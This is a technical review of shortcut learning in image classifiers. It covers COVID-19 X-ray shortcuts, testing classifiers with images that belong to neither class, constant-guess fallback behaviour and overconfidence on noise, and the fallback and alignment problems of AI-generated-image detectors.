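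*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* checks chest X-ray collections with "shortcut detectives", networks that each respond to one kind of difference between images, such as sharpness or contrast. If a detective can separate a collection's COVID-19 images from the others, a classifier trained on that collection could use the same difference as a shortcut. Detectives could separate the images by sharpness and by contrast in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but by neither in three collections curated by medical professionals.

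### Which cue training settles on

A network may not use a shortcut that is available to it. How uniform each class is and how easily the network can extract each cue both seem to influence which cues it uses.

We can extend the earlier arithmetic with naked bodies and clothing to show the effect of uniformity. Suppose that every default image has the same feature, *d*, but the target images come in five equally common kinds, each with its own feature. For every target image to score 4 and every default image −4, each target feature needs a weight of 4 − c and the default feature needs a weight of −(4 + c), where c is again the bias. The sum of the squared weights is 5(4 − c)² + (4 + c)², which is smallest when c is about 2.7. An image with none of these features then gets a 93.5% probability of "target", so the classifier is close to a default detector. If the target images are uniform and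 the default images come in five kinds, that probability is 6.5%.

This is because the weight on *d* is useful for half of the training images, while the weight on any one target feature is useful for only a tenth. It is easier to learn the class that one cue covers and assign everything else to the other class. This is a good argument for a varied negative set, even where variety adds no difficult cases. But the argument is only arithmetic, and there is little direct evidence from real images. The best example is among the X-ray classifiers below.

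There is much more evidence about ease of extraction. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2024) distinguish a cue's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input). They built artificial data with two cues. The core cue indicated the right label 90% of the time, and the shortcut was usually less reliable but stronger in the input. They then compared how much each trained network relied on the shortcut with how much the statistically best classifier for the same data would.

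Networks preferred the more available cue when both were equally reliable, and they preferred a less reliable shortcut if it was available enough. This bias was larger in deeper networks and very small in purely linear models. The linear last layer in the earlier clothing example behaved differently because either feature solved that task perfectly, so the choice between them depended only on the size of the weights. In this experiment neither cue is perfect, and the loss is lowest at one particular balance of the two.

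In images, a feature can be more available simply because it is larger. Hermann and colleagues made images with a circle and a square whose colours each partly predicted the label. A standard network relied too much on the larger shape, even when the smaller one was a better predictor. Backgrounds usually cover more of a photograph than the object does, which may be why they are common shortcuts. In Waterbirds, the benchmark of birds on land and water, the network recognised more of the birds on the "wrong" background when the researchers enlarged the birds, removed patches of the background or took away its colour.

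They also have a theory for very wide two-layer networks. Each cue has an availability *a* and a number *μ* that grows with its predictivity. A network with rectifiers (the usual nonlinear units, which turn negative values into zero) is more sensitive to whichever cue has the larger product *aμ*, so enough availability can make up for poor predictivity. The proof relies on several approximations, and the difference in sensitivity appears only in the ninth derivative of their measure. The theory therefore supports the direction of the effect but doesn't predict its size.

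Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, tested how much networks still learn about the real classes when the training images contain a planted shortcut. They put a white patch of 4 by 4 pixels on every training image, in a different place for each class. The images were handwritten digits, house numbers, items of clothing and the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Accuracy was nearly perfect on test images with the patches but much lower on test images without them, and the gap grew as training went on.

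The gap was smallest for convolutional networks and largest for vision transformers, which compare all parts of an image with one another. High learning rates (larger steps in training) also widened it. A short follow-up by Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026), under the same title, reports that transformers without information about position did nearly as well as convolutional networks, although its abstract describes them as especially prone to the shortcut. The architectures may rank this way in large part because the chosen shortcut was a position.

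A developer can also use a planted patch to test their own training procedure. To imitate a uniform default class, they could add the patch to the default images only, train as usual, and then check how the classifier labels default images without the patch. If it labels them "target", the procedure can produce a default detector.

### COVID-19 and the wrong control images

In early 2020, several teams reported that neural networks could detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. One team used 50 images of COVID-19 patients and 50 of healthy people and reported 98% accuracy. The COVID-19 images came from a public repository that most of the teams used, which collected pictures from scientific publications and doctors around the world. The healthy images came from an older collection of children's X-rays. If most of the COVID-19 patients were adults, as seems likely, a network that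 recognised children's chests could have scored nearly as well without learning anything about the disease. Comparing the images in the two classes before training would have revealed this risk.

Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, trained a network to identify which collection a chest X-ray came from when most of the lungs were hidden. They used the COVID-19 repository and three other collections, including the one of children, and painted a black square over the middle of every image. The area under the curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation, was at least 0.92 for every pair of collections. For comparison, a well-known network given images with the lungs visible had reached an AUC of 0.76 at telling pneumonia from healthy lungs.

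A second experiment was closer to how the published classifiers worked. Maguolo and Nanni trained the network to separate COVID-19 images from two of the other collections, again with the middle of each image removed, and tested it on new COVID-19 images and the collection they had left out. The AUC was 0.68 and 0.62 when the left-out collection was one of the two not restricted to children, and about 0.4 when it was the children's X-rays. An AUC below 0.5 means the network tended to rate the children's X-rays as more likely to show COVID-19 than the actual COVID-19 images.

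The network labelled nearly every test image "COVID-19". Maguolo and Nanni suspect that each control collection has a recognisable look, while the COVID-19 images have none because they come from many places. If so, the network learned to recognise its two control collections and put everything else in the COVID-19 class. This would make it a default detector, which the arithmetic predicts when the default images are more uniform than the target images.

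The result doesn't prove that the published classifiers behaved the same way, because hiding the lungs left the network with little but the images' source to learn from. The COVID-19 repository also had only 144 suitable images, and a network may fail to learn what a class looks like simply because it has seen few examples.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks like the published ones on X-rays with the lungs left in. They used 408 COVID-19 images from an updated version of the repository and over 100,000 images without COVID-19 from a single American hospital. The networks did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. Simpler networks did no better, and the gap remained when the researchers counted only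 patients whose X-rays showed visible signs of the disease.

To find the shortcuts, DeGrave and colleagues made maps of the pixels that influenced the output. The maps often highlighted the lungs, but also the edges of the image and the small letters that mark a patient's left or right side, which differ in style between sources. To check the letters' influence, they swapped them between a COVID-19 image and a control image. The log odds of COVID-19 (the score difference *t* − *d* from the softmax formula) fell by 5.6 for the COVID-19 image and rose by 13.9 for the control, which multiplies the control's odds by about a million. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. Moving the shoulders in a control image to the top corners, where they tend to be in the COVID-19 images, raised the log odds by 6.6.

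These edits show that the letters and shoulders matter, at least in the edited images. They don't show which class the letters are evidence for, because a swap removes one style of letter and adds the other at once. To separate the two effects, a tester would erase the letters and record the score before adding the letters from the other source.

Collecting both classes in the same region did not solve the problem. DeGrave and colleagues also trained networks on the Valencia images, where the COVID-19 cases and the controls came from similar sources. These networks, too, did well on their own test images and poorly on the American set. But the controls came from one hospital and the COVID-19 images from several, in different years. An inventory can miss such differences or make them seem harmless.

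Testing at a new hospital can also miss shortcuts. In both datasets, patients' positions in the X-rays differed between COVID-19 and control images, and networks could recognise a patient's sex. If COVID-19 is more common in one sex everywhere, a network can use sex as a cue and still pass the external test. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that real signs of the disease account for only a minority of their networks' performance.

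## Testing with images that belong to neither class

Comparing the two classes' training images shows which shortcuts a classifier could learn. A tester can start checking how the finished classifier behaves by giving it images that contain evidence for neither class. This test needs only the classifier's outputs, so it also works on a commercial filter whose training data are secret.

### Choosing and scoring the images

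Take the hypothetical nudity filter again, whose "safe" training images all show clothed people. Four kinds of test image are useful:

- noise, in which every pixel has a random value
- blank images in black, white, grey and the average colour of the training images
- unrelated objects and scenes, such as tools, food and landscapes
- near relatives of each class, which share some of its features, such as hairless cats for nudity and a full washing line for clothed people.

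A landscape is of course safe. It belongs to neither class here only in the sense that the training images contained nothing like it.

The tester records separately, for each kind of image, the share that the filter labels "target" and the average probability. Combining the kinds would make a filter that blocks all noise and passes all landscapes appear undecided. With 200 images of one kind, the share is accurate to within about 7 percentage points. A blank image counts as one observation no matter how many times the tester submits it.

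The tester then compares the results with the "neither feature" row of the earlier table. In that row, a target detector outputs "default", a default detector outputs "target", and a two-sided classifier gives probabilities near 50%.

Blank images are not always neutral. Sinhal, Sinhal and Sinhal (2026), in *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model*, asked MedGemma to sort microscope images of bowel tissue into nine types, one of which was "background". When they submitted a plain grey image and asked for the three most likely types, the model nearly always gave background 70%, fat tissue 20% and debris 10%. An empty slide does look plain, so the model may have based this answer on evidence in the image. Similarly, a white image could count as evidence for "safe" if many of the safe pictures used to train a filter came from clothing shops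 with white backdrops.

### The best constant guess

There is also a more general problem. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that a network's outputs often move towards one constant answer as its inputs become stranger. This constant is usually close to what they call the optimal constant solution, the output that would give the lowest average training loss if the network had to ignore its input:

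f\* = argmin over f of (1/N) Σ L(f, yᵢ)

Here N is the number of training images, yᵢ is the label of image i, and L is the loss. With cross-entropy loss, the best constant guess assigns each label a probability equal to its share of the training data. If 90% of the training images are default images, assigning "default" a probability of p for every image gives an average loss of −0.9 ln p − 0.1 ln(1 − p). This is lowest at p = 0.9, where it is 0.33, compared with 0.69 at p = 0.5.

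Suppose a filter trained on such data labels noise "default" with a probability of about 90%. The filter might be looking for the target and outputting "default" when it doesn't find it, but the result could also reflect only how common the default label was in training.

Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets, seven of images and one of Amazon reviews, and tested them on data that differed from the training data, such as sketches of ImageNet objects, skin images from other countries and blurred faces. To measure how much each test set differed from the training set, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish the two. The more easily the classifier could do this, the closer the network's outputs were to the constant guess. The trend held for convolutional networks and transformers, and for three losses.

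Some of these results would look the same if the networks had only become less confident. CIFAR-10, for instance, has ten equally common classes, so its constant guess is 10% for each, which is also what a network with no confidence in any class would predict. Better evidence comes from networks that predicted a number together with its uncertainty. Their predicted uncertainty rose towards the constant guess, whereas it would have fallen if the outputs had only shrunk. None of the eight datasets was a two-class image task with one class more common than the other, so the 90% example is an inference from the definition.

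### Why the biases take over

In the networks that Kang and colleagues examined, the features of training images lined up well with each layer's weights, while those of strange images lined up less well and produced smaller results, an effect that grew from layer to layer. By the last layers, little of the signal from a strange image remained, and the output depended mostly on the biases, which are the same for every input. The researchers also calculated the network's output with the signal at a late layer set to zero, and it was close to the constant guess.

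They partly explain why the biases end up there. In a simplified deep network with one bias at the end, that bias is proportional to the sum of the labels (+1 or −1) of the training examples nearest the decision boundary. It therefore reflects the label frequencies only if those examples have the same mix of labels as the whole training set. A filter trained on 90% default images could have a quite different mix near the boundary, and the constant would then differ from 0.9.

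The mechanism is also a reason to trust tests with unrelated photographs more than tests with noise. In the earlier arithmetic, the default detector labelled a landscape "target" because its formula contained a constant. A deep network may compute part of this constant from features found in nearly all photographs, such as smooth surfaces and continuous edges. Noise has neither, so a default detector could block landscapes and still return the constant guess for noise.

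Kang and colleagues describe two exceptions. The first was adversarial images, handwritten digits with small changes calculated to mislead the network. They produced larger features than ordinary digits and moved the outputs away from the constant guess. The second was a network that estimated people's ages from photographs. Blurring the faces moved its outputs toward the constant guess, but adding specks of noise made it predict higher ages. Kang and colleagues suspect that it had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. Noise can therefore be evidence for a class, just as a blank image can. The researchers do not yet know in general when the tendency will hold.

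### Retraining with balanced labels

A tester who can retrain the classifier can check whether label frequency explains its answers. One way is to train three networks on the same 20,000 images, 10,000 from each class, drawing default images 90% of the time for the first network, 50% for the second and 10% for the third. Only the label frequencies differ between the three training runs.

If the networks' probabilities are accurate, changing the class ratio from 1:1 to 9:1 moves every score difference by ln 9 (about 2.2) towards the more common class. The table shows the probability of "default" that the earlier classifiers would assign, after this shift, to an image with neither kind of evidence.

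| Explanation of the answer | 90% default in training | 50% default | 10% default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Two-sided classifier | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Target detector | 0.998 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| Default detector | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.002 |

When the default label is rare in the training data, the target detector still outputs "default" for images that belong to neither class, while the constant guess switches to the more common label. Retraining with different label frequencies can't distinguish the constant guess from a two-sided classifier, which also relies only on label frequencies when it finds no evidence for either class.

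Real networks may shift by less than 2.2, particularly if they already fit all their training images with high confidence. The tester should therefore train each version several times from different random starting weights and look for a consistent change. The tester should also check how the original developer drew the training images, because some training programs draw both classes equally often even if one has far more files, and the constant guess is then already 50%.

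Testers who can't retrain the classifier can roughly correct its outputs for the classes' unequal shares of the training data. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection on Imbalanced Data Distribution* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) uses a formula that divides each class's probability by that class's share of the training labels, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If 90% of the training images are default, an output of 90% "default" becomes 50%, while 99.8% becomes 98%. The formula assumes that the original probabilities are accurate, which is doubtful for strange images, so retraining is the better test.

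Classifiers with many classes provide evidence that label frequency matters. Liu and colleagues used a version of CIFAR-10 in which the most common class had 100 times as many images as the rarest. They tested three methods for detecting images that belong to none of the classes, and the images each method missed tended to get the labels of common classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition with Calibrated Outlier Class Learning* (Miao, Pang and colleagues, 2023) reports the same pattern. However, the common classes also contained more varied images, which could have led the networks to accept more kinds of picture into those classes. Keeping the set of images fixed and varying only how often each class is sampled avoids this problem.

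### Making the constant guess a cautious one

A developer can also make use of the constant guess. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict the reward for each possible action, where a correct label earned 1 point, a wrong label lost 4 and abstaining earned 0. With ten equally common classes, always choosing the same label earns an average of 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 points, so the best constant prediction favours abstaining. On four image datasets, these networks abstained more often as the images became stranger, while ordinary classifiers almost never abstained. Kang and colleagues present this as a demonstration that the choice of loss affects how a network behaves on strange inputs, not as the best available method.

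The same rewards would not work for a filter trained on 90% default images. Always answering "default" would earn an average of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5 points, compared with 0 for abstaining, so the filter would tend to pass strange pictures. With balanced labels, always answering "default" would average −1.5 points, and the best constant answer would be to abstain, which could mean sending the picture to a human moderator. Alternatively, the developer could keep the 90% share and raise the penalty for a wrong label above 9 points.

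### Confident answers to noise

The tendency towards a constant guess seems to conflict with a well-known finding that networks can be very confident about meaningless images. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, gave random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits. On average, it assigned 91% probability to the digit it chose, whereas a constant guess would assign about 10% to each digit.

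The two findings are compatible, because outputs can move towards the constant guess and still be far from it. In the same experiment, the classifier was more confident on a randomly chosen real digit than on a noise image about 90% of the time. Its confidence on noise was still too high for anyone to recognise the problem from a single output.

Results also vary a lot between networks and types of noise. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) smoothed their noise images and stretched the contrast, then measured an average confidence of 46% for another digit classifier and 83% for a CIFAR-10 classifier. *Cautious Deep Learning* (2018) reports that the ImageNet classifier Inception-v4 gave noise images an average probability of only 8% for its top label, "kite", though this is still over 80 times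 what each label would get if the probability were split equally among the 1,000 classes.

Hein and colleagues also proved that the confidence of the usual networks with rectifiers approaches 100% sufficiently far from the training data. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every class score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. Multiplying all of an image's pixel values by larger and larger numbers eventually moves the image into a region that it never leaves. From then on, the score differences grow linearly with the multiplier. With two classes, for example, a difference of 0.05α − 1 is 0 when the multiplier α is 20 and 9 when α is 200, which softmax converts to probabilities of 50% and 99.99%. The proof requires only that no two classes have identical weights in a region.

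Hein and colleagues note that the theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have a maximum and an image can't be scaled up without limit. To test how much this limit matters, they scaled up noise until a network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median multiplier was 1.5 for digits and 8.1 for CIFAR-10. They then brought the pixels back into the valid range, and over 98% of these images still received more than 95% confidence. Low average confidence on random noise therefore doesn't guarantee low confidence on every meaningless image, especially if someone is searching for exceptions.

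The theorem does not apply to some modern networks because they use layer normalisation, which rescales the features of each image to a standard size. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, point out that this keeps the scores within a limit. Batch normalisation, which rescales features using statistics from the training set, may not. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved that a single layer normalisation is enough to limit the outputs of infinitely wide networks that predict numbers. A network with limited scores can still be very confident about an image that belongs to neither class, since a score difference of only 10 gives 99.995% confidence.

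The proof and the constant guess apply to different kinds of unusual image. Multiplying the pixel values makes a pattern stronger without changing it, so the features grow. An unfamiliar pattern tends to match the weights less well than a photograph does, so the features shrink. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) similarly limits its account of diverging outputs to networks that predict unbounded numbers without normalisation. It also warns that a plausible constant can be more dangerous than an absurdly large output because people are less likely to question it.

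### Familiar and unfamiliar samples

Near relatives of the training images often produce confident errors for another reason. In *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples*, Li and Hoiem trained classifiers on some members of each class and tested them on others. For instance, they trained a cat-or-dog classifier on 20 dog breeds and 9 cat breeds, then tested it on 5 other dog breeds and 3 other cat breeds. All of these "unfamiliar" images had a correct label, and they deliberately excluded irrelevant images, such as a pizza.

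The cat-or-dog classifier mislabelled 1.6% of animals from familiar breeds and 9.5% of those from unfamiliar ones. A classifier of men and women, trained on faces aged 18 to 59, was wrong on 2.8% of new faces in that age range and 14.7% of faces outside it. Among predictions with at least 99% confidence, its errors were 12 times as common for unfamiliar ages.

Images of near relatives still have fur, ears or facial features that the network learned to use, so there is less reason to expect its feature activations to fade. The network can treat these as evidence for the wrong class, so its result for a near relative doesn't measure the fallback output. If a nudity filter confidently blocks hairless cats but passes landscapes, it probably treats the cats' skin as evidence of nudity.

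Li and Hoiem reduced the overconfidence by averaging ten networks and calibrating them, which means dividing their scores by a number chosen on held-out images. On unfamiliar cats and dogs, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 7.8 to 4.2 percentage points. This makes the probabilities more trustworthy, but doesn't show which evidence the networks use.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

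Many recent tests with blank images and noise examine vision-language models, which respond in words to a picture and a written question. Platforms can use these models as filters by asking whether a picture contains nudity. The models don't learn from one fixed list of labels, so there is no simple constant guess to compare with their answers. They can also decline to answer.

Vision-language models vary widely in how often they answer questions about blank or noise images. According to *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered questions about black, white, grey and noise images 73 to 75% of the time. Hong and Quan (2026) found in *To See or To Please* that, when shown blank images, the newer Qwen3-VL models refused 93 to 98% of the time, while Pixtral-12B committed to an answer 72% of the time.

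Offering an "unknown" option doesn't reliably help. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 chose it for 81% of images heavily degraded with noise but only 5% of those degraded with black. The 8-billion-parameter version never chose it for either. These results are hard to reconcile with the high refusal rates that Hong and Quan measured for the same model family, unless how the question is asked makes a large difference.

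Sinhal and colleagues asked MedGemma for probabilities for all nine tissue types and forbade any commentary. It gave zero for every type on all 1,800 submissions of the grey image. Without the ban on commentary, it never did this. When given noise instead, with the ban in place, it returned usable probabilities 99.9% of the time. Because the results depended on both the prompt and the image, a tester should use the exact prompt that the filter will use and try both noise and blank images.

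None of these experiments changes the label frequencies or scales the pixel values, so they don't test the constant guess or the proof by Hein and colleagues on current models. They do show that confident answers to empty images still occur.

### Interpreting the results

The result is clearest when the classifier gives images from neither class the label that was less common in training. If 90% of the training images were default images and the filter still blocks most tools, food and landscapes, it can't just be guessing the more common label. It falls back on "target" for ordinary photographs, as one would expect from a default detector. It is important to vary the test images, because a set full of beaches might contain enough skin-coloured sand to trigger a target detector.

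If the filter passes nearly all the unrelated photographs at all three label ratios, it is not a pure default detector. It may still rely on a shortcut such as bare skin, or the beds and sofas common in its training pictures of nudes.

After balanced training, probabilities near 50% could come from a two-sided classifier or from features that have faded. A tester with access to the network can investigate by comparing the size of its late-layer features on the test images and on training images. If the features are much smaller on the test images, fading is the more likely explanation. If they are about the same size, the network is probably still responding to something in the picture, though not necessarily to anything a person would call evidence.

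None of the unrelated images contains the target, so this test can't measure how much the target raises the classifier's score. For example, a nudity filter could correctly allow every landscape and still miss most nudity outside a bedroom.

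## A worked case: detectors of AI-generated images

Researchers have measured this kind of failure most directly in detectors of AI-generated images. These detectors can label nearly every real image correctly and still miss nearly every fake from an unfamiliar generator. The target class is generated images, or fakes, and the default class is real images, mostly photographs. A good fake looks real to people, so a detector has to rely on faint traces that the generator leaves in the pixels.

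These traces depend on how the generator works. A generative adversarial network (GAN) is trained to fool a second network, which is trained to detect fakes, and it produces an image in one pass. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step.

### A constant answer that looked like guessing

Ojha, Li and Lee (2023), in *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models*, studied a detector that another team had published in 2020. Its training set consisted of 360,000 real images and 360,000 fakes from a GAN called ProGAN, and it worked fairly well on fakes from other GANs. Ojha and colleagues also tried it on newer kinds of generator, with equal numbers of real and fake images in each test:

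| Generator | Kind | Real images labelled correctly | Fakes labelled correctly | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | GAN | 98.6% | 62.9% | 80.8% |
| GauGAN | GAN | 99.4% | 59.1% | 79.3% |
| LDM | diffusion | 99.6% | 3.1% | 51.3% |
| Guided | diffusion | 99.1% | 4.7% | 51.9% |
| DALL-E (open version) | builds images piece by piece | 99.6% | 4.9% | 52.3% |

The detector averaged 51 or 52% in the last three tests because it labeled nearly every image "real". A constant answer scores 50% on a balanced test set, and so does random guessing on average, but guessing gets about half of each class right. Reporting accuracy separately for each class distinguishes the two and requires no extra testing.

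Label frequency can't explain the preference for "real", because the two training classes were the same size. A badly placed threshold is a more serious possibility, since the detector might have scored the new fakes higher than the real images but both below the cut-off. To check this, Ojha and colleagues chose whichever threshold worked best on each test set. Accuracy on the three newer generators still reached only 60 to 65%. The scores contained a little information about these fakes, but no threshold could have made the detector useful.

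### "Real" as a sink class

Ojha and colleagues then plotted the features from the detector's second-to-last layer using t-SNE, which places images with similar features close together on a flat map. The plot included four groups: ProGAN fakes, the real images used to train ProGAN, diffusion fakes, and the real images used to train the diffusion model. The ProGAN fakes formed one cluster, and the other three groups were mixed in a second.

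The researchers call "real" a sink class, because it takes in anything that the detector doesn't recognise as a GAN fake. They also note that the ProGAN cluster was much tighter, and infer that the features these fakes share were easier for the detector to learn. The tightness is weaker evidence, since t-SNE can distort cluster size.

To examine the fine detail of each generator's images, Ojha and colleagues subtracted a blurred copy from every image, averaged what remained over 2,000 images, and calculated how strongly patterns of each spacing were present. The GAN images had a distinct repeating pattern that the diffusion images and the photographs lacked. They suspect that the detector learned to detect this pattern and ignore nearly everything else, because the pattern was enough to separate the training classes.

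Another detector in the same paper supports this explanation. It was trained on the frequency patterns of CycleGAN images, and it scored 99.9% on CycleGAN and 99.7% on StarGAN, which leaves a very similar pattern. On every other generator, it scored close to 50% while labelling nearly all real images correctly.

In the terms of the earlier table, the 2020 detector is a target detector whose target evidence is a shortcut, because it finds the traces of one family of generators rather than of generation in general. This fits the earlier arithmetic in which a network learns the more uniform class, since ProGAN's fakes share a fingerprint and photographs have much less in common. Training on LDM fakes instead leads to the same problem. The same kind of network then had an average precision of only 60 on GAN images, where a random ranking would score about 50.

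### Features that the task did not shape

If training makes a network ignore everything except one pattern, a possible remedy is to use features that were not trained on this task. Ojha and colleagues used CLIP, a network trained to match 400 million images with their captions, and froze its weights. CLIP turns each image into a list of 768 numbers. The researchers computed these lists for the ProGAN fakes and the real training images, then classified new images in two ways. One method finds the training images with the most similar lists and uses their labels. The other trains a single weighted sum of the 768 numbers.

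Across 19 test sets, the original detector averaged 64.7% accuracy, the weighted sum averaged 81.4%, and a vote among the nine most similar training images averaged 84.3%. On unseen diffusion models and DALL-E, the weighted sum and the vote both scored about 82 to 84%, compared with 53 to 58% for detectors with trained features.

The most informative comparison is with a CLIP network whose weights could change during training. It averaged only 60.6% but still labelled 98.4% of real images correctly, so it had the same fault as the original detector. The frozen CLIP network had the same architecture and starting weights, so training the features must have caused the fault. Frozen features from networks trained on ImageNet also did worse than CLIP's, so freezing helps only if the features are already good.

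Going by the published averages, the repaired nine-neighbour version caught about 76% of fakes, up from 30%, but mislabelled 7.4% of real images, up from 0.5%.

It also didn't determine which label the detector falls back on. *Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images* (Rajan, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) tested the frozen-CLIP detector on six groups of newer fakes. When trained on ProGAN fakes, the detector labelled 95% of real images correctly but caught 13 to 24% of the fakes. When trained on LDM fakes, it caught 69 to 92% but labelled almost half of the real images "fake".

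The same reversal appears in the results that *SimLBR* (Dhakal, Khanal and colleagues, 2026) reports on Chameleon, a test set whose generated images people had mistaken for real ones. The frozen-CLIP detector caught 3% of these fakes after training on ProGAN images. After training on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a diffusion model, it caught 75% but classified only 41% of the real images correctly. Changing the training fakes changed which class the detector fell back on for difficult images, even though CLIP's features stayed the same. A tester therefore has to measure the fallback output of each trained detector, and can't infer it from the method.

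### Making the real and fake images match

Sometimes a detector relies on accidental differences between its training classes instead of on a generator's traces. *What makes fake images detectable?* (2020) describes how this can happen when real and fake images differ slightly in file format, saved size or resizing method. If all the test sets share the same difference, the detector seems to generalise better, because it can use that difference on every new generator.

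Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026), in *BIAS-ID*, ran a controlled experiment on which class such a cue becomes evidence for. They trained three detectors on photographs and matching fakes from the generator FLUX. For the first detector they compressed only the real images, and for the second only the fakes. For the third they compressed images from both classes by random amounts. They then measured each detector's score shift,

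Δ(x) = C(T(x)) − C(x),

where C is the probability of "fake", x is an image and T(x) is the same image after compression. The averages over several levels of compression were:

| Training images compressed | Shift on real images | Shift on fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Only real | −0.49 | −0.57 |
| Only fake | +0.62 | +0.25 |
| Both, by random amounts | +0.08 | −0.03 |

In the first two detectors, compression moved the scores of both real and fake images towards the class whose training images had been compressed. If compression had only destroyed useful traces, the scores would have moved towards 0.5 from opposite sides. Accuracy alone can't distinguish between these explanations. The measure would also work for other suspected cues, such as the side markers on the COVID-19 X-rays, if the tester adds or erases one cue at a time.

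Rajan and colleagues tried to remove the accidental differences from the training data. They started from a strong detector of diffusion images, known as Corvi after its first author. All of its training fakes measured 256 by 256 pixels, while many of the real images were larger. The training process cropped every image at random and resized the crop to that size. This shrank many crops from real images but only ever enlarged those from fakes. The detector learned this difference, and it was more likely to call a real photograph fake if it had been enlarged.

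Their solution uses a part of the generator itself. A latent diffusion model such as LDM includes an autoencoder, which has an encoder that compresses an image into a smaller set of numbers and a decoder that turns those numbers back into an image. Normally the diffusion process produces the numbers and the decoder makes the picture. Rajan and colleagues skipped the diffusion and passed each of 179,257 real images through the encoder and decoder:

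fake image = decoder(encoder(real image)).

The copy has the same content, size and shape as the original, so the decoder's traces are almost the only difference a classifier can learn. Every image from the generator passes through the decoder, so a classifier that detects these traces should also work on ordinary fakes.

It did, and it needed less data. With 1,000 training images per class and a threshold that flagged 5% of real images as fake, the aligned detector caught 83% of fakes and Corvi caught 47%. With the full training set, accuracy on fakes from the generator Playground rose from 82% to 95%. It reached 99% when each original was in the same training batch as its copy and both were cropped identically.

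Rajan and colleagues also trained a detector without any photographs. Its "real" images were 100,000 abstract patterns drawn by short computer programs, and its fakes were autoencoder copies of those patterns. After the researchers adjusted its threshold on a validation set, it caught at least 98% of the fakes from each of six groups, but it also labelled 15% of real images fake, which is too many for most uses. This detector can't have learned what photographs look like, so it must be a target detector that relies on the decoder's traces.

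Alignment has two limits. First, the copies don't inherit every property of the originals. Many of the real training images had traces of a compression format that the autoencoder did not fully reproduce, so the detector learned to treat those traces as evidence that an image was real. Second, "real" is still the sink class. FLUX's autoencoder is very different from LDM's, and the two aligned detectors caught only 10% and 26% of FLUX's fakes, compared with 3% for Corvi.

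Other methods create matching fakes differently. DRCT runs real images through the diffusion process itself, while B-Free, according to *Degradation-Consistent Paired Training for Robust AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026), repaints them with Stable Diffusion 2.1. The choice matters because a detector still learns the traces of the source used to make the fakes, even when those fakes are perfectly aligned with real images. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reduce the Artifact Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, compared training on autoencoder copies with training on copies that a GAN had restored from degraded versions of the same photographs. Training on the autoencoder copies gave better results on diffusion fakes, and training on the GAN-restored copies gave better results on GAN fakes.

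Training one detector on both kinds of copy did not reliably combine the strengths of training on each. The researchers attribute this to conflicting gradients, meaning that the two kinds of copy push the weights in opposite directions. But their measurements suggest that the two tasks are mostly unrelated, which could still make them hard for one network to learn together. The cosine between the two gradients, which would be −1 for exact opposites and 0 for unrelated directions, averaged 0.015 over 50 batches and was negative in 14 of them. The researchers instead trained a separate expert on each kind of copy, froze both, and trained a small network to combine them.

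### Stay-Positive: only generator traces count

Better training data do not settle how a detector should treat an image that has no familiar traces. Two recent methods treat such images in opposite ways.

Rajan and Lee (2025), in *Stay-Positive*, argue that an image is fake if and only if it contains a generator's traces, so evidence of realness should have no influence. Their method applies to a detector whose last layer receives features that are never negative. Call these features hᵢ, their weights wᵢ and the bias b. The score for "fake" is then

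(sum of wᵢhᵢ over positive weights) + (sum of wᵢhᵢ over negative weights) + b.

The first sum, which Rajan and Lee call the fake score, can only make the image seem more fake. The second, their real score, can only make it seem more real.

They used these scores to find out why Corvi has trouble with FLUX. They passed 3,000 photographs separately through the autoencoders of LDM and FLUX, which gave two copies of each. Corvi's fake scores were much lower for the FLUX copies, and its real scores were often stronger. LDM's autoencoder reproduces small details such as text poorly, while FLUX's reproduces them well, so a detector trained on LDM's fakes may learn fine detail as evidence for "real". Unlike the 2020 detector, Corvi is two-sided, and its evidence for "real" became less reliable when generators improved.

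Stay-Positive keeps the detector's features fixed and retrains only the last layer, starting with all weights at zero. After each training step, it resets any negative weight to zero. The finished layer can only add up evidence for "fake", so an image with no such evidence gets a score equal to the bias. In the earlier worked example, *t* stands for generator traces and *d* for evidence of a real photograph. The constraint rules out every formula with a negative weight on *d*. Of the remaining formulas, the target detector, 8*t* − 4, has the smallest weights.

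Corvi's average precision on FLUX images rose from 57.3 to 99.3. The aligned detector from Rajan and colleagues improved from 80.6 to 90.5. Results hardly changed on generators that both detectors already handled well.

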